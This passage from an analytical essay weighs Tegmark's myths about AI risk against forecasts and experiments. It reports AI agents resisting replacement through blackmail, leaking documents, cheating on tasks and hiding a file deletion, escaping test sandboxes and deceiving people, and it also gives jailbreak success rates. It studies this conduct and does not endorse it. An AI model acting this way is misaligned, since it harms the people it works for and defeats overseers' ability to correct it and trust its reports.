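The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%). It reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s, when the chance conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). These figures are approximate, because medians of many people's answers don't combine exactly, but they put the experts of 2026 close to the poll result in Tegmark's book.

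The panel may be too cautious. It also forecast the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of human expert work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this measure. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

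The date also depends on how AGI is defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Anthropic's newest model is "almost" there. Tegmark's definition requires AI to match people at *any* cognitive task, so a single persistent weakness could delay AGI for years.

### Do worried people still say "decades"?

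Tegmark wrote that people who worry about superintelligence think it is at least decades away, which was a fair description of his allies. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* in 2014 that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. He explained that they wanted to start early because making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. Tegmark said in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* that the systems people feared might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years.

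Many prominent worriers now give much earlier dates. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, less than a year away, though he also lists ways this could fail to happen. In September 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had made strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

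None of these is a forecast of superintelligence itself, and Alexander still leaves a 25% chance that even AGI comes after 2045. But Tegmark's reply no longer describes the beneficial-AI movement. The worry he listed as mistaken, that superintelligence might be only years away, is now an ordinary position within it.

### How fast AI is improving

The earlier dates depend heavily on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying this at Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to the summary by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

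The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check all the evidence for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

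On the other hand, METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, on an index that combines many benchmarks. If the two measurements are comparable, even METR's lower figure of 1.4 implies that recent progress was about 2.7 times as fast as progress from 2022 to 2024 (1.9 × 1.4).

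OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a less favorable result the same month when it tested six models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers the previous round, explains that standard. Graders check each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and only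 a score of 100% would justify handing the task to a model. The best models averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

No model passed any task, but this is slightly less striking than it sounds, because Epoch had removed a chart-making task after a model learned to do it acceptably most of the time. The result is still good evidence that current models cannot replace a researcher. It is also compatible with METR's result, because METR estimated how fast models are improving on tasks with clear answers, while Epoch checked whether they can yet do open-ended work without supervision.

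AI can speed up research without being able to take it over. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher would still have to do the other half, and so would work only twice as fast. For the researcher to work ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90% of the work, including much of the open-ended judgement at which Hong and colleagues found them weakest. How soon they can do that is probably the most important unknown in current forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet contribute fully autonomously to the most important parts of training a model, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

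### Who is worried

The claim that only Luddites worry about AI was false in 2017, and the audience laughed when Stuart Russell mentioned it during his talk in Puerto Rico. The clearest public evidence against it came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who were running the leading AI companies, also signed.

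People who spend their careers building AI are not Luddites. But their signatures don't show that they are right, and Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, has dismissed the fear of extinction. The 2023 survey is better evidence of what ordinary researchers think than a list of famous names. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The typical worried researcher therefore doesn't meet Tegmark's definition of a Luddite, which includes being convinced of disaster.

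### What the insurance argument supports

Tegmark adds that people don't have to think the risk is high to support safety research. A small chance that a house will burn down justifies spending a modest amount on home insurance, and a small chance of an AI disaster likewise justifies spending a modest amount on research. The comparison is imperfect because insurance pays people after a fire, and extinction would leave no one to pay. Safety research is more like a smoke alarm, but the reasoning still works if the research has some chance of preventing the disaster.

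As a made-up example, suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion, and a 15-year halt to advanced AI would cost the world $2 trillion a year in lost benefits, or $30 trillion in all. To break even, each would have to reduce the probability of a disaster by its cost divided by the damage the disaster would do.

| Damage from a disaster | Research breaks even if it cuts the risk by | A halt breaks even if it cuts the risk by |
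|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion, about a year of world output | 0.01 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.0001 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

Research is easily justified in both rows. In the first row, a halt would have to cut the risk of disaster by 30 percentage points to be worthwhile, so someone who puts that risk at 5% cannot justify one. In the second row, the same person could justify a halt if it worked and did not just move development somewhere less careful. Extinction would arguably be worse than either row allows. The case for a halt therefore depends on how bad the disaster would be, how likely it is and whether a halt would prevent it. The insurance argument was meant to avoid those disputes. It supports the modest research programme that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2015, but the moratorium that the institute now wants needs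 further arguments.

### Who decides what counts as a myth

In 2016 ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, published its own list of five AI myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make humans stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. It described AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors". Tegmark, by contrast, treats the risk of disaster as a serious subject that myths obscure.

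A claim is a myth if the evidence contradicts it. "Only Luddites worry" is a myth because anyone can look up who signed the statement and see that they aren't all Luddites. A forecast is harder to debunk before its date arrives, so Tegmark's entries on 2100 reject only claims of certainty. By that standard, he could agree with ITIF that "AI will exterminate humanity" is a myth, since nobody knows that it will. But ITIF also concluded that policymakers should do everything possible to accelerate AI. To justify that, it would have to show that the chance of disaster is too small to matter, and comparing AI with a tractor doesn't show this.

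## Whether the danger is malice, consciousness, robots or competence

Tegmark's explanation of the danger depends on AI systems pursuing goals, which a tractor does not do. Five of the myths in his table relate to this danger. His reply to the myth about evil matters most because it contains his central argument.

### The anthill

People who build a hydroelectric dam don't usually hate ants. But if an anthill stands in the valley they want to flood, the ants drown. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, Tegmark says that the beneficial-AI movement wants to keep humanity out of the ants' position. His argument has four steps:

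1. A superintelligent system is very good at reaching its goals, whatever they are. This follows from Tegmark's definition of intelligence.
2. Its goals may differ from people's goals.
3. When the two conflict, the more capable side tends to get its way.
4. So people could suffer great harm from a system that has nothing against them.

The third step doesn't follow from the second, because different goals need not conflict. A stamp collector and a rose grower can live next door to each other for decades, and most anthills are never flooded by a dam. The argument works only if AI systems with many different goals would all come into conflict with people, and chapter one doesn't explain why they would.

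A decade earlier, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, because those tendencies help with almost any goal. His example in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from doing that. It will also protect its goal from being changed, since its future self would then no longer pursue chess, and try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, which are useful for nearly everything.

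If an AI's goals differ from people's, its tendency to acquire resources brings it into conflict with them, because they need the same land and energy. The conflict is harder to end if the AI also protects its goals, since it may resist an engineer who discovers that it has the wrong goal and tries to correct it.

Omohundro assumes that the system pursues its goals consistently. He argues that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. A system that can improve itself would remove such flaws. Ordinary chess programs don't resist being turned off, but they aren't a counterexample because they can't reason about the off switch. The argument seems weaker for modest goals. A system that keeps one warehouse at 18 degrees has little use for the rest of the planet, unless it keeps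 using resources to become slightly more certain of success.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador made the main objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate history. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve, so they lack one and can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, intelligence and the urge to dominate do not always go together. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for access to mates.

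This argument is a good answer to films in which a computer develops a desire for power, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot has no survival instinct either. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and Omohundro's argument requires only that a system have a goal. Stuart Russell's well-known reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Russell also wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in his World Economic Forum article, that a sufficiently capable system will seek survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

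Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, it loses 0.01 for the effort but is sure to deliver the coffee, so its expected score is 0.99. The robot therefore disables the switch. If its designers subtract 0.1 for tampering, the expected score for disabling the switch falls to 0.89, and the robot leaves it alone.

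Both sides could accept this arithmetic. Omohundro says the drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and the penalty counteracts one. The two sides disagree about how hard it is to find the right penalties. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun said a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Omohundro expects a powerful system to treat each barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, for example, it might build another agent without the aversion.

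Neither picture fits today's language models very well, because nobody specifies their goals as a score for a task such as getting coffee. Their behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text and then on how to respond. Experiments on these models are therefore a better guide to their behaviour than the chess robot example.

### Blackmail and espionage

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would harm the company they worked for. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read a fictional company's emails and send its own. In one scenario, Alex learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In another, Alex worked for a military contractor, and a competitor asked it for confidential blueprints.

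The experimenters could give Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests, and have the company move in a different direction. They could also threaten Alex with replacement. The results below cover seven of the models, with 100 runs for each figure.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
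| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The espionage results come closest to the anthill example. Alex had nothing to gain for itself by leaking the blueprints, because the emails guaranteed that it would keep its job and the leak would not have increased its influence. Yet all 16 models leaked them at least sometimes. When the experimenters removed both the goal conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in a single run. The models' written reasoning also fits Tegmark's account. Models wrote that blackmail was unethical and chose it anyway as the best way to protect the goal.

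The middle column fits Omohundro's theory less well. According to the emails in those runs, the replacement had the same priorities and performed better, so a system that cared only about the work had no reason to object. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, as the theory predicts, but Claude Opus 4 mostly continued. In some runs models doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, and in others they simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. One possibility is that the models picked up a habit of self-preservation from the writing of humans, who evolved a survival instinct. That would undercut LeCun and Zador's point about evolution, because an AI system could then acquire the habit without evolving it.

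LeCun and Zador also cite Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Anthropic similarly told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people, exploit private affairs or disclose confidential information. In runs with both a goal conflict and a threat, these instructions reduced the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37% and espionage from 96% to 75%, so a written rule helps but can't be the only safeguard.

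These rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely and ruled out ethical alternatives. When it published the results, it knew of no such case in real deployments, and newer models may behave differently. The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider that possibility first, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. If those statements reflected what the model treated as true, the artificial setting probably made it behave better.

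### Hostility that nobody asked for

Betley and colleagues reported a result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, that is harder to reconcile with Tegmark's reply. They gave GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on code with deliberate security flaws. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The hostility was a by-product of much narrower training and did not arise from a conflict between goals.

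Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal activity before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into separate patterns called features. Several of the features that changed corresponded to misaligned characters. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text. A plausible explanation is that sabotaged code is the sort of thing a villain would write, so training on it makes the model more villainous in general.

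A later study of four open models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model could bring it nearly back to normal. A search of a million web documents for the sources of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories did not reliably make models hostile, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses based on the same content did.

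Tegmark goes too far in calling malice a "red herring", though he could rightly reply that a model doesn't need to hate anyone to produce hostile text. In his analogy, the ants drown because the builders want something else, whereas a model playing a villain may aim at harm itself. Developers who looked only for conflicting goals could miss this, because they would not expect the task of writing code to involve a general change of character.

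There are two reasons not to overstate the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the hostility as broad but uneven across test questions. It also seems easy to fix once someone notices it, because Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples.

### Cheating on ordinary work

Cheating is less dramatic than blackmail but easier to imagine in an office. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents take shortcuts that satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. As in Tegmark's anthill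 example, though on a smaller scale, harming others in pursuit of a goal needed no malice.

The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result.

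Newer models from the same developer often did better. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the rate for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Greater competence evidently doesn't have to bring more cheating, which gives some support to LeCun's faith in engineering. But part of the improvement could come from models recognising that they were being tested, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes claimed to do.

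If the 0.8% rate held in everyday use, a company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would get 80 cases of cheating a day. Most would be trivial, but Faisal also cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to other, more serious misbehaviour, as also happened with the insecure code.

### Malicious people with competent AI

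Tegmark's choice between a malevolent machine and a competent one leaves out a malevolent person using a competent machine. This is odd, because his book opens with a team of people who use an AI to take over the world. LeCun and Zador, who dismiss the fear of an AI takeover, list "weaponization by bad actors" among the real risks. Tegmark does name lethal autonomous weapons as a genuine controversy in the online text, but his table of myths doesn't cover people misusing AI.

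Tegmark wants AI to have goals "aligned with ours", but people disagree about goals, so better alignment would not necessarily reduce the danger. A system perfectly aligned with a terrorist would be worse than one that often failed to obey. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, and attackers look for wordings that get around the refusals.

Gray Swan measures how often attempts to get help with biological weapons get past AI models' safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 24 tries at the 2.9% rate would give a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and developers can close accounts. Even an attacker who gets an answer still has much to do before they have a weapon.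 But this danger requires neither superintelligence nor an AI with its own goals, so it can arrive earlier than the one Tegmark describes.

### Consciousness

Tegmark argues that people's safety depends on what an AI system does, not on whether it is conscious. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the injury is the same whether or not it feels like something to be the car. LeCun and Zador blur this distinction when they ask why a "sentient" AI would want to take over the world, because a system without any feelings could also resist being switched off.

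Whether a driverless car is conscious doesn't matter to the pedestrian it hits, but consciousness can still matter to whether the future goes well, and Tegmark thinks it does. In the same chapter of *Life 3.0* he says that a universe without awareness would be pointless. That makes consciousness crucial to Larry Page's hope that digital minds will succeed humanity. If those minds felt nothing, they could fill the galaxy with machines and mathematics, and it would be pointless by Tegmark's standard. If they did have feelings, people would have to consider what they owed those minds, including when deciding whether to switch one off. The table covers neither problem because it is about danger to humans.

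### Goals, robots and control

Some people doubt that a machine can have goals at all. Tegmark gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of its movements is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and someone running away from it would have reason to fear it even if it had no sense of purpose. He uses "goal" only in this narrow sense, to describe behaviour without making any claim about experience.

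Tegmark's heat-seeking missile refutes the myth that machines can't have goals, but it doesn't support the rest of his argument. The missile corrects its course, but it can't plan far enough ahead to protect its off switch or collect resources. Omohundro's drives require a system that can predict how its actions will affect its own future. The models in Anthropic's experiment did some of this when they inferred that being replaced would prevent them from serving their goal.

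Tegmark considers robots a distraction because a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to cause harm. It could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people who didn't know whom they were working for. It could also try to get people to keep supplying it with chips and electricity, which partly answers the objection that AI depends on people for them.

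Events in 2026 made the internet part of this easier to believe. The swarm of agents that Amodei cited as a reason to slow down was taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Agents also escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Faisal. Semafor reports that an Anthropic model deceived real people online in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute. These were tests of hacking ability, so the agents were partly doing what their testers wanted. The institute was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

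As evidence that AI could control humans, Tegmark points out that humans control tigers by being smarter rather than stronger. The comparison establishes less than his table might suggest. A clever hiker who meets a tiger alone does not control it. People control tigers with rifles, fences and the help of other people, which took time and cooperation to develop as well as intelligence. LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Tegmark allows for this in the online text, where he writes only that people who give up their position as the smartest on the planet *might* also give up control.
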